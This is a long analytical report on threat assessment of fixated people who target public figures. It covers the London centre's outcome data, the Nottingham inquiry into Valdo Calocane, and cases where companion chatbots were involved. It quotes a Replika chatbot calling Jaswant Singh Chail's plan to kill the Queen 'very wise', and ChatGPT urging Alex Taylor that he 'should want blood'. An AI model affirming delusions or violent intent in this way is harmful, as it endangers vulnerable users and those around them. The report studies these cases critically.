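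These figures show that a small office in London could persuade overstretched local services to act, even for patients they had lost touch with. They are weaker evidence that anyone was safer. The centre was trying to get people into care, so the admission rate measures how often local services did what it asked. The centre also rated its own level of concern before and after it intervened. The study came from an early period, when there was a backlog of people with obvious psychosis, and the admission rate fell to around 35% once the centre had worked through them.

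A later study, *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment* (2016), used a better measure. James and Farnham used police and health records from 100 consecutive cases to count what each person had done in the one and two years before the centre intervened, and in the same periods afterwards. They found significant falls in worrying letters, approaches and the number of times police had to deal with the person. James and colleagues had given percentages in 2014, before the study was published.

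| Change after the centre intervened | One year before and after | Two years before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate communications | −42% | −47% |
| Approaches | −77% | −68% |

There was no comparison group, which matters a great deal because people come to the centre's attention when their behaviour is at its worst. Suppose that 100 people each visit a palace once every two years on average, at random times. Staff open a file on each person after one of these visits and then do nothing. The two years up to and including that visit would contain about 200 visits, made up of the 100 that led to the files and about 100 others. The next two years would contain only about 100, so visits would have halved without any help from staff. Counting only one year before and after, visits would fall by two-thirds, from about 150 to 50.

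Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The real figures for approaches, like the invented ones, show a larger fall over one year than over two, but the figures for letters do not. Some of the improvement is therefore probably an artefact, unless the researchers left out the incident that prompted each referral. Psychotic episodes also often subside, and a person who spends part of the following year in a locked ward has less opportunity to approach a public figure.

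Most of the results held whether or not the person had been compulsorily admitted to hospital. This could be because the centre's other measures, such as community care or a visit from local police, also work, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Comparing these people with similar people whom no such centre had dealt with would help to separate the two explanations, and a randomised trial would do so better, but neither study did either.

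Busby-McVey told the inquiry that the centre has no accurate data on how many of the people it deals with later commit a crime, kill themselves or are detained under mental health law. It hands each case to local services and usually hears no more unless they choose to report back. So the published results are about letters, approaches and police call-outs, and nobody can say whether the centre has reduced serious violence. Attacks on public figures are so rare that even a good trial with a few hundred people would be unlikely to show whether it had.

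### Results from other countries

New Zealand and every Australian state now have a version of the model. The Queensland centre opened in 2013 and was the first outside Europe. Pathe, Lowry and colleagues (2015) reviewed its first 12 months in *Assessing and managing the threat posed by fixated persons in Australia* and concluded that its results supported the approach. New Zealand's first review of its cases found that 44 of 87 people were seriously psychotic, and that only 10 of those 44 were in care. Barry-Walsh (2025), in *Liberty or life*, counts more than 700 referrals since the New Zealand service began, half of them for people with a psychotic illness and another 10% for people with a mood disorder.

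The New Zealand figures strongly suggest that many people who write to politicians need a doctor and don't have one, but they don't show what happens once these people get one. Barry-Walsh, a psychiatrist at the New Zealand centre, cites a study that offers some evidence on the effects of treatment. It found that compulsory treatment in the community reduced hospital admissions by 18% among people with psychotic disorders and shortened their stays by about three days. But the study covered psychiatric patients in general and measured time in hospital, not threats or violence.

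*Management of Patients Who Make Threats Against Elected Officials* (Riess, Gonzalez and Korenis, 2018) describes a US patient in their thirties who was followed for almost two years. The patient had schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with severe disturbances of mood, and believed that the president and first lady were making insulting remarks through an implanted satellite chip. The patient kept calling the emergency number and threatening the president, and the Secret Service brought the patient to a New York hospital. The patient had already been admitted three times in the previous year for similar behaviour.

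The doctors spent a long time winning the patient's trust and, with the patient's agreement, involved the Secret Service agents in the plan. The patient had refused medication on admission but eventually accepted a monthly antipsychotic injection and daily lithium, and left hospital with a court order for further treatment. Nearly two years later the patient was still in treatment and the Secret Service had closed its investigation.

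The doctors did several things at once, so the case cannot show which of them helped. The case also began at a low point, as the London cases did. Still, the person's three earlier hospital admissions provide a rough comparison, because the person went back to making threats after them. The person in the phone mast case also relapsed after the first discharge. In both cases, lasting improvement came with treatment that continued after the person went home.

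### Treatment or prosecution

Threatening the American president is a federal crime, so prosecutors could have taken that patient to court. Often there is much less to prosecute. Colin, for example, has only written too many letters and stood on a pavement. A court might fine him or order him to stay away from the minister, but he would still believe that the tie was a message, and he might take a further punishment as a reply. If the delusion makes him write, treating it deals with the cause.

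Prison can also delay treatment. Under New Zealand law, doctors can treat prisoners for mental illness against their will only after a transfer to hospital. Barry-Walsh reports that the share of the prison population transferred each year fell from 2.31% in 2001 to 0.67% in 2015, as demand outgrew the number of secure beds. A psychotic letter-writer sent to prison there might therefore serve the whole sentence untreated.

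Treatment can help the fixated person as well as the politician. Barry-Walsh and colleagues argue that these centres improve care for disturbed people, make them less likely to get a criminal record, and give them a better life. Relatives may benefit even more. James and colleagues quote a 1989 American report that argued that the people most at risk from someone who pursues public figures are family members and neighbours, who have no bodyguards.

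Farnham compares helping the whole group, rather than searching for future attackers, to treating high blood pressure. Doctors cannot tell which patients will have a stroke, so they treat everyone with high blood pressure and prevent some strokes without knowing whose. The comparison is a good argument for treating psychosis widely. But blood pressure tablets have been tested in large trials and people can refuse to take them, whereas half the people in the London outcome study went to hospital under compulsion.

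In practice, treatment and prosecution are seldom alternatives. The man with the phone mast got into hospital because he broke a window. The centre then urged the MP to press charges, since a conviction would probably have brought the man more resources for care, but the MP refused, not wanting to seem heartless. Barry-Walsh describes something similar in New Zealand, where a minor offence can get a homeless, psychotic person assessed when nobody has been able to arrange it, because a psychiatric team sees them at court. A judge can also combine punishment with treatment, as in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 and began his prison sentence in a psychiatric hospital. The better-supported claim is that illness should be assessed early and treated, whether the person arrives through a doctor or a court.

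### Compulsion and unwelcome opinions

In England and Wales, doctors can detain someone for the sake of that person's own health, even if the person is not dangerous. James and colleagues rely on this to argue that protecting politicians and looking after fixated people overlap "almost exactly". On this view, people are admitted to hospital because a local doctor finds them ill enough to need it, not because they annoyed a minister.

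Farnham writes that mental illness alone is not a reason for the centre to take on a case, so patients get priority because of the threat to somebody prominent. The centre also influences the local doctor's decision. James and colleagues point out that psychiatric services take more notice of other psychiatrists than of the police, and they describe the centre's report on the man with the phone mast as one that "compelled action". This influence is useful when the centre is right, but it makes the centre's errors harder to correct.

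An error can have serious consequences. In New Zealand, compulsory treatment in the community usually means long-acting injections, and clinicians can enter a patient's home to give them. Māori patients are more likely than others to be under community treatment orders. The government plans to require evidence that a person lacks the capacity to decide about treatment, and Barry-Walsh expects this to make compulsion harder to use. That would protect some people who can make their own decisions, but leave untreated others who are too suspicious to accept help.

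A unit that protects politicians and assesses whether their critics are ill could be misused. To guard against this, New Zealand's law excludes political, religious and cultural beliefs from its definition of mental disorder, and patients can appeal to a judge and then to a tribunal. London requires fixation and threat as well as illness. Even with these safeguards, it is still hard to tell an unlikely complaint from a deluded one. A nurse who has read 300 pages about ties may not check whether Colin's housing appeal really was mishandled. The phone mast team made this sort of mistake about the man's career, although it was right about his illness. The outcome figures do not show how many complaints had some basis in fact.

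People with a grievance and no treatable illness, such as many of the querulants in the royal files, fit the model least well. When no doctor can act and no crime has occurred, the centre arranges for several agencies to keep watch and report any change, which may continue for months or years. It can also ask police to remove a gun licence, which does not require a diagnosis. James and Farnham report that most of their results held for people driven by a grievance. This is encouraging, but regression to the mean would affect this group too. For someone like Colin, it might also help if an official outside the minister's office reviewed the housing decision, but none of these studies tested that.

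### Valdo Calocane at MI5 headquarters

On 31 May 2021, a public holiday, Calocane travelled from Nottingham to Thames House, the London headquarters of the security service MI5. He rang the buzzer and asked to be arrested. Armed police arrived and found him calm and cooperative, though he was wearing heavy black clothes on a hot day. He told them the person he wanted to see was not in and he was waiting for a taxi. Nobody asked him why he had wanted to be arrested. One officer asked whether he wanted to speak to the police, and he said no. The officer later told the Nottingham Inquiry that the aim had been to build a rapport and keep him relaxed.

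The next day a police intelligence team emailed the centre to ask whether it knew him. The request was only a name check, but the centre treated it as a referral because he had travelled so far. The email mentioned a record for criminal damage and said he had been "too ill (physical or mental health)" to prosecute for a suspected assault in May 2020. Officer X and a forensic social worker found no evidence that he was fixated on Thames House or posed a threat to it. They recorded him as a nominal and took no further action.

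Officer X says the decision would probably have been different if Calocane had visited repeatedly, written persistently to someone in the building, tried to break in or brought a weapon. A history of threatening a protected person or site would also have counted for more than a single assault on a member of the public.

Farnham, who supervised the pair, does not remember the case but would normally have approved their decision. He thinks the long journey and the odd request together suggested that Calocane might be mentally ill. Busby-McVey, however, wrote in a statement that there was no evidence of mental disorder in the encounter. Both agree that the case did not meet the threshold.

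His doctors knew much more, because in November 2020 he had told them that he heard the voices of a group of people, some of them from MI6 and the police, who said he should be punished for past crimes. His request to be arrested at the door of MI5 looks like a response to those voices. But the centre's staff checked only police records at the first stage and normally looked at medical records after they had taken a case on. They would have needed his medical records to see why they should take his case. The inquiry's chair, Deborah Taylor, called this "a sort of Catch 22". Busby-McVey agreed, but she had also said that an assessor could have looked at the medical records if it seemed necessary, so it is unclear how firm the rule was.

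A fuller entry on the Police National Computer might have prompted someone to look. Lawyers at the Nottingham Inquiry read out a record of the May 2020 incident, in which a woman jumped from a first-floor window to escape a stranger who was kicking in her door. The entry described him as apparently suffering from a mental health episode, which is much less ambiguous than the wording in the email.

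Nobody told the people treating Calocane about his visit to Thames House. Two days after it, on 2 June, mental health staff went to see him at home because his mother feared that he was relapsing. They found him cheerful and looking forward to a master's degree, and concluded that he was well. The Metropolitan Police had sent a report to Nottinghamshire Police, but the centre does not routinely share information about people it turns away.

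This seems a more serious weakness than the decision to reject the case. The centre's psychiatrists had written in 2014 that doctors often need to hear what the police know, and its NHS staff could have looked up his GP without reading his medical notes. If the centre rejects about 500 referrals a year, calling the GP in each case would mean about ten calls a week. But many people who had done nothing worse than ring a buzzer would then have a police report on their medical file.

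No one can know whether a call would have saved anyone. Calocane already had the kind of local care that the centre tries to arrange. The service later discharged him, and a nurse told the inquiry that this was because staff could not find him, according to Healthcare Management's *Nottingham killer was discharged because trust 'couldn't find him'*. On 13 June 2023 he stabbed Barney Webber, Grace O'Malley-Kumar and Ian Coates to death in Nottingham, then drove into three other people and seriously injured them. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter on the grounds of diminished responsibility, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Nottingham Inquiry Opening Hearings* (2026) records.

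Busby-McVey thinks that a few minutes' conversation, two years before the killings, gave the centre little chance to prevent them. The centre has since begun to request body-worn video routinely, search social media and run a 24-hour on-call service, but she believes none of this would have changed the assessment. Under questioning, she accepted that the centre might have looked more closely if the officers had learned that he thought MI6 was watching him.

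The inquiry has not yet made any findings. It finished hearing evidence in June 2026 and heard closing submissions on 8 and 9 September, according to Serjeants' Inn Chambers' *Nottingham Inquiry* (2026). It is due to publish its conclusions by April 2027.

None of the people Calocane attacked was a public figure, so the centre would have had no role in protecting them. Farnham has recommended extending the centre's methods to seriously ill people who do not threaten public figures, with closer links between police, doctors and social services. Cubitt and colleagues propose a trial of a similar unit for domestic violence. Either proposal would produce many more referrals to psychiatric services, which Farnham says already have too few beds and too little money to carry out the plans they are given.

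## Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

One of the fullest public accounts of a fixated person confiding in a companion model comes from an English criminal court. On Christmas Day 2021, police at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old former supermarket worker who had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. For three weeks he had been exchanging messages with Sarai, a girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika. He pleaded guilty in February 2023, and the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days before sentencing him. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) reviews that evidence and explains which parts the judge accepted.

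### The plan came before the app

Chail comes from a Sikh family and visited Amritsar with them in 2018. He later said he was angry about the massacre there in 1919, when British troops fired on a crowd and killed hundreds of people. He told one of the psychiatrists that in early 2021 he formed a plan to kill the Queen, mainly as revenge and partly to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied unsuccessfully to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces. He later accepted that he had made some of these applications to get close to the royal family.

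In September he searched online for information about Christmas at Sandringham, the Queen's house in Norfolk. He looked for a gun on the dark web, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow. He joined Replika on 2 December.

The chatbot therefore did not give him the idea. The early date is open to some doubt, because the evidence of his intentions that spring comes from what he said and wrote, and he may have rewritten parts of his journal. He told another psychiatrist that he had planned for two or three months and had exaggerated in his earlier accounts. Even if that is true, he was planning by October, and there is evidence besides his word for the September searches and the purchase of the crossbow.

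Jonathan Hall, the terrorism law reviewer, has used the case to illustrate the dangers of chatbots. According to the technology site DIGIT, his official report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), warns that chatbots can create a "closed loop of terrorist radicalisation". Chail is a poor example of acquiring extreme beliefs from a chatbot, because he already had the plan and the weapon. Hall also called Chail's case the only one he knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, points out that this is no longer true.

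### What Sarai replied

Replika users choose their companion's gender and appearance, and paying users can engage it in sexual role play, according to BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. It was Chail's chatbot that raised the subject of role play, on 9 December. Guernsey Press' *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen exchanged sex talk* (2023) reports that Nigel Blackwood, the psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution, told the court there were 5,280 messages and the two had chatted almost every night from 8 to 22 December. Newsio's *How AI could transform the future of crime*, a repost of a Sky News article, puts the total above 6,000. Even the lower figure averages about 230 messages a day.

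The judge quoted or described a few exchanges, and journalists reported others that the prosecution had read out or shared with them. The table covers the main replies about the attack, Chail's state of mind or his beliefs about Sarai.

| Date in December 2021 | What the chatbot replied | Effect | Where the reply appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | That it was "impressed" he was an assassin and still loved him | Encouraged | Press only |
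| 11th | That it wanted to prevent his death, and that his purpose was to live | Discouraged | Judge's remarks |
| 13th | That it did not think he was mad, delusional or insecure | Encouraged | Judge's remarks |
| 17th | That his purpose of killing the Queen was "very wise" and he was "very well trained" | Encouraged | Press only |
| Not given | That he could do it "even if she's at Windsor" | Encouraged | Press only |
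| Not given | "You have to", when he asked whether he had to try | Encouraged | Press only |
| 18th | That it was an AI and "a robot through and through" | Discouraged his belief in Sarai | Judge's remarks |
| 19th | That their love was real | Encouraged his belief in Sarai | Judge's remarks |
| 22nd | That it would be all right to go after his target earlier than planned | Encouraged | Judge's remarks |
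| 24th | That it would never let him die the next day, but that they would be united in death | Both | Judge's remarks |

The replies marked "press only" come from Guernsey Press' *AI chat bot encouraged Star Wars fan to attempt attack* (2023), the BBC article, and Lee's live BBC coverage of the sentencing, *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (2023). The wording is probably accurate, since the Crown Prosecution Service released images of some of the chats. The dates for two of the replies, the 5th and the 17th, are inferred from the judge's account, which gives Chail's side of those conversations but not the replies.

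All four of the chatbot's replies that appeared only in the press encouraged Chail. Of the six in the judge's remarks, three encouraged him, two discouraged him and one did both. Newspaper readers could easily have concluded that the chatbot had encouraged him throughout. Neither selection is a fair sample of the several thousand messages, and the prosecution had chosen the ones that reporters saw.

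Sarai did not always agree with Chail, although Valentina Pitardi, a researcher on companion apps, told the BBC that AI friends always agree with the user. The chatbot generally gave him reassurance when he asked for it, but it objected when he wrote that he would probably die. Its replies seem to have depended heavily on what he had just written, and Jonathan Hafferty, one of the psychiatrists, called them "fairly randomly generated".

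The reply of 13 December has had less attention than the "very wise" reply, but it may have been just as harmful. Chail was asking whether something was wrong with his mind, four days before he named the Queen as his target. A friend might have taken the question as a reason to get him to a doctor. On 14 December, Chail wrote that he had tuned his car radio to static and heard voices in it.

The exchange of 18 and 19 December was a different kind of missed chance, because Chail had begun to test his belief. He suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and asked how much of it had been a lie. The chatbot truthfully answered that it was an AI. He asked whether its love had ever been real, and by the next day the chatbot was assuring him that it was.

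On Christmas Eve the chatbot, Sarai, told Chail it would never let him die, which most people would take as an attempt to stop him. But it also agreed that death would unite them, and this gave Chail a reason to go ahead because he already believed he would meet Sarai after death.

### The surrender

At 8.06 on Christmas morning, Chail sent his sister and about thirty other people a video in which he said he was going to assassinate the Queen. In the accompanying message, he wrote that his death was near. A few minutes later, a protection officer saw him walking slowly through the private grounds and asked whether he could help. Chail answered that he was there to kill the Queen. The officer drew a taser and told him to drop the crossbow, and he did.

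In February 2022 Chail told police that he had been hiding in a perfect position when he started to think about what he was doing and remembered that "she told me my purpose is to live". He said he then realised he was not a killer and walked out to the officer. When detectives asked whether he had really given up because the plan was not going to work, he said no. Hilliard accepted that he had abandoned the plan because he remembered Sarai's words. His barrister later told the court that it was important to him that he had surrendered, according to The Journal's *Man who broke into Windsor Castle with crossbow to kill late Queen*.

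The chat record supports part of this, because the chatbot told him on 11 December that his purpose was to live. The rest depends on his own account, which he gave while still unwell. Three weeks before the first interview, he had told staff at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, that Sarai was still with him. A doctor had found him fit for interview, but he did not start antipsychotic medication until March.

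His behaviour is also consistent with wanting the police to kill him. He walked up to armed police with a crossbow, having expected the guards to kill him, and told detectives that at that moment he had not cared whether the police shot or arrested him. However, he put the weapon down as soon as the officer told him to.

If Sarai's message did make the difference, it did so almost by accident. The chatbot had objected to Chail's death, and none of its published replies told him not to kill the Queen. Two weeks later, he worked out for himself that someone whose purpose was to live should not kill anyone.

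### Three psychiatrists

Two of the three psychiatrists had treated Chail at Broadmoor. Hafferty was responsible for his care from February to November 2022, and Christian Brown then took over. The third, Blackwood, interviewed him for four hours in March 2023 and read his records and the other doctors' reports.

Hafferty believed that Chail had gradually lost contact with reality before the offence. In his account, rejection by the military, a sense of failure and growing hopelessness led Chail to plan a heroic death at the hands of the castle guards, and the anti-monarchist story was a way of making sense of it. The Independent's *Teen who threatened to kill late Queen with crossbow* reports that Hafferty told the court Chail had been sad when the Queen died in 2022. Hafferty was not convinced that Chail would have tried to kill her. BBC's *Windsor Castle crossbow intruder wanted 'heroic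 end', court told* quotes him as saying that the intention was "much more suicidal" than some of the evidence suggested.

Brown diagnosed Chail with a first episode of psychosis and mild to moderate depression. In court, Brown described three signs of psychosis: Chail felt that he was on a mission, he had a relationship with Sarai, and he had taken on the identity of a Sith, a villain in the *Star Wars* films (Booth, 2023, *Moment police stop crossbow attacker who claimed he was told to kill*). He called himself Darth Chailus and said that a metal mask was his true face.

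Blackwood saw Chail as a naive, lonely and angry 19-year-old with no direction in life. Chail's twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died and the pandemic had cut him off from people his own age. Blackwood thought that Chail wanted notoriety and a purpose, and that he could tell his *Star Wars* fantasy apart from real life. Chail had called himself "a delusional mad bastard" in his journal, which Blackwood took as a sign that he still had some insight. Chail had also carried out a careful plan over several months while hiding it from his family.

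A central disagreement concerned four figures, a woman and three men, whom Chail had seen or heard on and off since he was abused as a child. He told Blackwood that he could control them and had never believed they were real. If so, they were closer to imaginary friends than to hallucinations. But at Broadmoor he had said that the voices came from outside his head and that the figures, whom he called angels, really existed. The judge noted that he had not been consistent about this.

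The psychiatrists also disagreed about whether Chail understood what Sarai was. Blackwood wrote in a report that Chail could still recognise that he was talking to an AI, citing Chail's question about its programming. In court, however, Blackwood took a "neutral" position on whether Chail had realised Sarai was artificial, according to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘encouraged’ man who planned to kill queen, court told* (2023). The prosecution argued that Chail had been testing the technology and became emotional when it gave answers he did not expect. Hafferty rejected this and said calling a chatbot an angel was not normal behaviour for a user.

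Brown's evidence partly resolves the dispute. Booth reports that Brown told the court Chail saw the chatbot as "a conduit to a spiritual Sarai". On that view, Chail could know that Replika was software and still be deluded, because he believed that somebody else was speaking through it. The fact that he knew he was using an AI is therefore weaker evidence of sanity than the prosecution suggested.

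The three disagreed much less about the chatbot's effect. Brown thought that Chail's loneliness, depression and wish to die had made him particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Hafferty said it was arguable that some of its answers had pushed him towards suicide and killing, and that the program was not sophisticated enough to detect either risk. Blackwood, who thought Chail was sane, agreed that the app's supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions.

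This agreement carries some weight because it includes the expert who disagreed with the others about nearly everything else. But all three judged the messages knowing what Chail had done, and Hafferty remarked that knowing the outcome made some of the replies difficult to read.

### What the judge decided

Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December, but not when he first thought of killing the Queen. Hilliard could not say exactly when the illness began, but thought September 2021 was the earliest likely time. That spring, Chail was living at home and able to work, and nobody was worried that he was losing touch with reality. Hilliard concluded that the psychosis had become attached to preoccupations Chail already had.

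He concluded that Chail had become psychotic because Chail believed that avenging injustice was the purpose of his life, that he was or was becoming Darth Chailus, and that through the app he could talk to an entity he would join after death. The judge accepted that Chail had sometimes tested whether Sarai was real, but agreed with Hafferty that Chail had not accepted the results.

The judge also considered what had happened to the four figures while Chail was in hospital. The three men disappeared before Chail took any medication. Blackwood thought this counted against psychosis, but the judge attributed it to the therapeutic surroundings. Sarai disappeared only after treatment began, and the prospect of losing her had distressed Chail. The judge reasoned that if Chail had been able to control her, he could have called her back. The timing suggests that the drug made Sarai disappear but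 does not prove it, because by then Chail had also spent two months in hospital, presumably without the app.

The judge concluded that Chail was autistic, agreeing with Hafferty and Brown rather than Blackwood. On this question he gave more weight to the clinicians who had looked after Chail for months than to a four-hour interview. Chail's autism was relevant mainly because it could have made him more prone to a psychotic episode. The judge also found that depression, on the border between mild and moderate, had made Chail more willing to accept that he might die.

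The judge recorded the psychiatrists' opinions about the encouragement Chail received from the chatbot, Sarai, but did not himself conclude that it made the offence more likely. He treated Sarai as part of the delusion and as the source of the thought that ended the attack, and he did not reduce the sentence for anything it had said. Newspaper headlines about a chatbot encouraging an assassin therefore go beyond what the court found.

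### Hospital first, then prison

Chail had admitted three offences. The rarest was attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, under the Treason Act 1842. CPS's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty* explains that Parliament created the offence after two men had pointed pistols at Queen Victoria, to deal with crimes less serious than high treason. The maximum sentence is seven years, even for someone who meant to kill. The other offences were carrying an offensive weapon in public and making threats to kill, the latter because of the video.

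| Offence | Before mental disorder (months) | After allowing for mental disorder | After credit for pleading guilty | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign | 80 | 66 | 44 | 44 |
| Offensive weapon | 42 | 35 | 23 | 16 |
| Threats to kill | 96 | 80 | 53 | 48 |
| Total | 218 | 181 | 120 | 108 |

The first column already includes small reductions for Chail's age, remorse and clean record. The judge then took about a sixth off each sentence for mental disorder and a third off what remained for the guilty pleas. He shortened two sentences again so that the total would be proportionate to a single plan. That left nine years in custody followed by five on extended licence, during which the authorities can supervise Chail and return him to custody if he breaks the conditions.

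Chail begins his nine-year sentence at Broadmoor under a hybrid order. Section 45A of the Mental Health Act allows a judge to impose a prison term and send the offender to hospital first. Chail moves to prison when he is well enough, and his time in hospital counts towards the nine years. Before the Parole Board can release him, he must serve half of the first two sentences and two-thirds of the third, which comes to 62 months, less any credit for time in detention before the sentence. The board must also consider his release safe.

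Brown had recommended a hospital order instead, which would have meant treatment with no prison term. Chail would not necessarily have been released sooner, because a court can add restrictions to a hospital order. Brown explained in evidence reported by Booth that, under those restrictions, Broadmoor would have needed the Ministry of Justice's permission even to move him to a less secure unit.

Hilliard rejected a hospital order on its own mainly because of how responsible Chail was, as he had conceived the killing and taken steps towards it before he was ill. That also affected how dangerous he might be in future. If psychosis had caused the whole plan, successful treatment might have removed most of the risk, but Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts while sane.

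The judge also considered what treatment Chail still needed. The doctors wanted to work with him on the childhood abuse, to lower the risk of another psychotic episode, and expected this to take about 18 months. The judge was satisfied that a prison could manage his autism, his psychotic disorder and any return of the depression after that, since he was willing to take his medication. Supervision on licence would protect the public after his release.

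There is no sign of an appeal. In August 2026, the judiciary's web page for the Central Criminal Court case *R -v- Chail* (2023) still showed only the sentencing remarks.

### If he had never joined Replika

Without the app, Chail would probably still have gone to a royal residence that Christmas. By 2 December he had the plan and the crossbow, and according to the judge's findings, he may already have been psychotic. His September searches suggest he had also chosen the time of year. On Christmas morning he tried to send his sister an email saying he didn't think much could have stopped him.

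He would also have had encouragement, since he told Brown that the angels had encouraged him and told Blackwood that the four figures had said he was on the right path. The woman among them may have predated the app, because he remembered a female voice from childhood and said in hospital that she and the app were the same person. Replika gave her a face and a way to answer him in writing.

The app's most likely contribution was to make him more willing to die. He told Brown that being united with Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motivation, and the chatbot had agreed to this the day before he entered the castle grounds. He was depressed and suicidal in any case, so the app may have strengthened a wish he already had.

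The chatbot may also have affected when and where he went. On 22 December it reassured him about acting earlier than planned, and he booked a train to Windsor the same day, though he still waited until Christmas Day. His searches in September had been about Sandringham, and he wrote in his journal that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle. Hafferty thought the chatbot seemed to be guiding him on the location, but the published extracts do not show whether it suggested Windsor or repeated a place Chail had mentioned first.

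Sarai's effect on Chail's secrecy is harder to judge. Chail wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and that he had told a horse in a field who he was and what he was going to do. He evidently wanted to tell someone. Without a chatbot he might have told a person who could raise the alarm, but he had already kept the plan to himself for months. The judge's remarks mention no letters to the royal family, so palace staff who check the post would have had nothing to pass on to the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre. The remarks also do not indicate whether anyone at Replika noticed the messages, and the company had not responded when the BBC published its article.

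If Chail's account of his surrender is true, the app also helped to end the attack. Without it he might have stayed in hiding with a loaded weapon, or the guards might have shot him. The app could have made him both more likely to set out and less likely to go through with the attack, and the evidence does not show which effect was larger.

The full chat log would show how often the chatbot discouraged Chail, who first brought up Windsor, and whether he became more determined after the encouraging replies. Blackwood assessed all 5,280 messages, but the public has seen only a few dozen, usually without the ones before and after. Chail never gave evidence, so no lawyer could question him about what the replies had meant to him. Replika in 2021 was much cruder than current chatbots, so even the complete log would be a poor guide to how a newer model would have answered him.

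## Two ChatGPT users whose delusions turned towards public figures

In 2025, two ChatGPT users developed delusions that came to involve public figures. Alex Taylor, a Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, wrote that he wanted to kill the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Police shot and killed him. A Danish student with no psychiatric history tried to help politicians protect Europe from American tariffs. He spent less than a week in hospital and recovered.

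### Alex Taylor and "Juliet"

Taylor was 35 and lived with his father, Kent, in Port St. Lucie. The New York Times first reported his death, and Rolling Stone later obtained transcripts of his conversations. Al-Sibai summarises both investigations in *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman*. Kent Taylor also described his son's last weeks to the local television station WPTV, in *Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns after son's deadly encounter*.

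Taylor had used ChatGPT before without trouble. Early in 2025 he began using it to help him write a novel about corporations that had taken over the world through AI. He then dropped the novel and started to study AI itself, including ways to get round a model's safety restrictions. He wanted to build a "moral" AI that would mimic the human soul, and he fed Eastern Orthodox religious texts into ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. These experiments produced a persona in ChatGPT that he called Juliet and came to regard as his lover.

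The affair lasted just under two weeks. In mid-April the persona's messages began to describe OpenAI murdering her. Kent Taylor told WPTV that they included "They are killing me, it hurts" and a request for revenge. His son was inconsolable, and Kent held him while he grieved. Taylor decided that OpenAI had killed Juliet because she had revealed her powers, and he kept searching ChatGPT for traces of her.

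According to these accounts, the story of the murder came from the chatbot, whereas Chail had his plan and his crossbow before he opened Replika. But a language model continues the text it is given. Taylor had supplied a plot about ruthless corporations, a machine with a soul and the name of a heroine who dies, so it would have been unsurprising for the model to continue with a death scene. The full transcript might show that he had asked for one, or had suggested the murder himself.

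ChatGPT also encouraged his anger. Taylor wrote in graphic terms that he wanted to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and he came to believe many of the company's executives were Nazis. When he asked for pictures of Juliet, he got images of a murdered woman with brown hair, and he suspected the company of taunting him. Al-Sibai quotes replies from his last days that urged him to "burn it all down" and told him, "You should want blood. You're not wrong."

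Kent Taylor believes that his son had defeated some of ChatGPT's safeguards. If so, an ordinary user who typed the same threats might have received different answers. Taylor's son had also stopped taking his psychiatric medication without telling his father. Al-Sibai does not say when this happened, so the son may already have been relapsing when he fell in love with Juliet, or he may have stopped later, partly because of the relationship.

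### The last day

On 25 April, Kent Taylor told his son that the AI was only an echo chamber for his own thoughts, and his son punched him in the face. Kent remembers naming Claude when he said this, so his son may have been confiding in more than one model by then, although the published replies all come from ChatGPT.

Kent called 911, hoping the police would take his son somewhere safe. According to Suggest, a website that retold the case, Taylor then picked up a kitchen knife and said he would make the police kill him, and his father called 911 again to warn them. Taylor went outside to wait. He wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet, and the chatbot answered with details of crisis counselling. When the officers arrived, he charged at them with the knife, and they shot him dead.

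That answer is the only one in these accounts that pointed him towards help. It came after he wrote plainly about his own death, whereas ChatGPT had agreed with his threats to kill somebody else. Journalists chose which replies to publish, so they may have left out earlier warnings. Al-Sibai concludes from the transcripts that Taylor had planned all along to die this way. But he sent the message quoted as proof after the first 911 call, so it is good evidence of his intentions in his last minutes and weak evidence of them in the preceding week.

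Kent Taylor complains that the police sent no crisis intervention team and made no attempt to calm his son. Police chief Leo Niemczyk answered that the officers had no time to plan a less lethal response. WPTV's *Father of man killed in Port St. Lucie officer involved shooting* describes a 30-second body camera clip in which two officers arrive and Taylor's son runs at them. Both men could be right, since an officer facing a knife at close range has few choices, but somebody had decided earlier whom to send and how close they should go. Niemczyk said that word of a possible "suicide by cop" came as the officers were arriving. The 911 recordings would show how much the dispatcher knew before then, but the police had not released them two months after the shooting.

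None of these accounts describes Taylor trying to contact Altman or travelling to find him. He made his threats to ChatGPT, so they went to the servers of Altman's company. Al-Sibai mentions no warning from OpenAI to the police. Taylor endangered his father, two local officers and himself, which fits the old American finding that relatives and neighbours are most at risk from those who pursue public figures.

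### The student who wanted to protect Europe

Klaus Munkholm, the psychiatrist who treated the Danish student, described the case in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026). His co-author, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry at Aarhus University, had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Munkholm read the student's entire correspondence with ChatGPT, so the evidence is much better than in Taylor's case.

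The student was in his twenties. Neither he nor anyone in his family had a history of mental illness, and he did not use drugs. He was under some strain, with a master's thesis to finish, an injured foot and an ill relative. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until, three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen.

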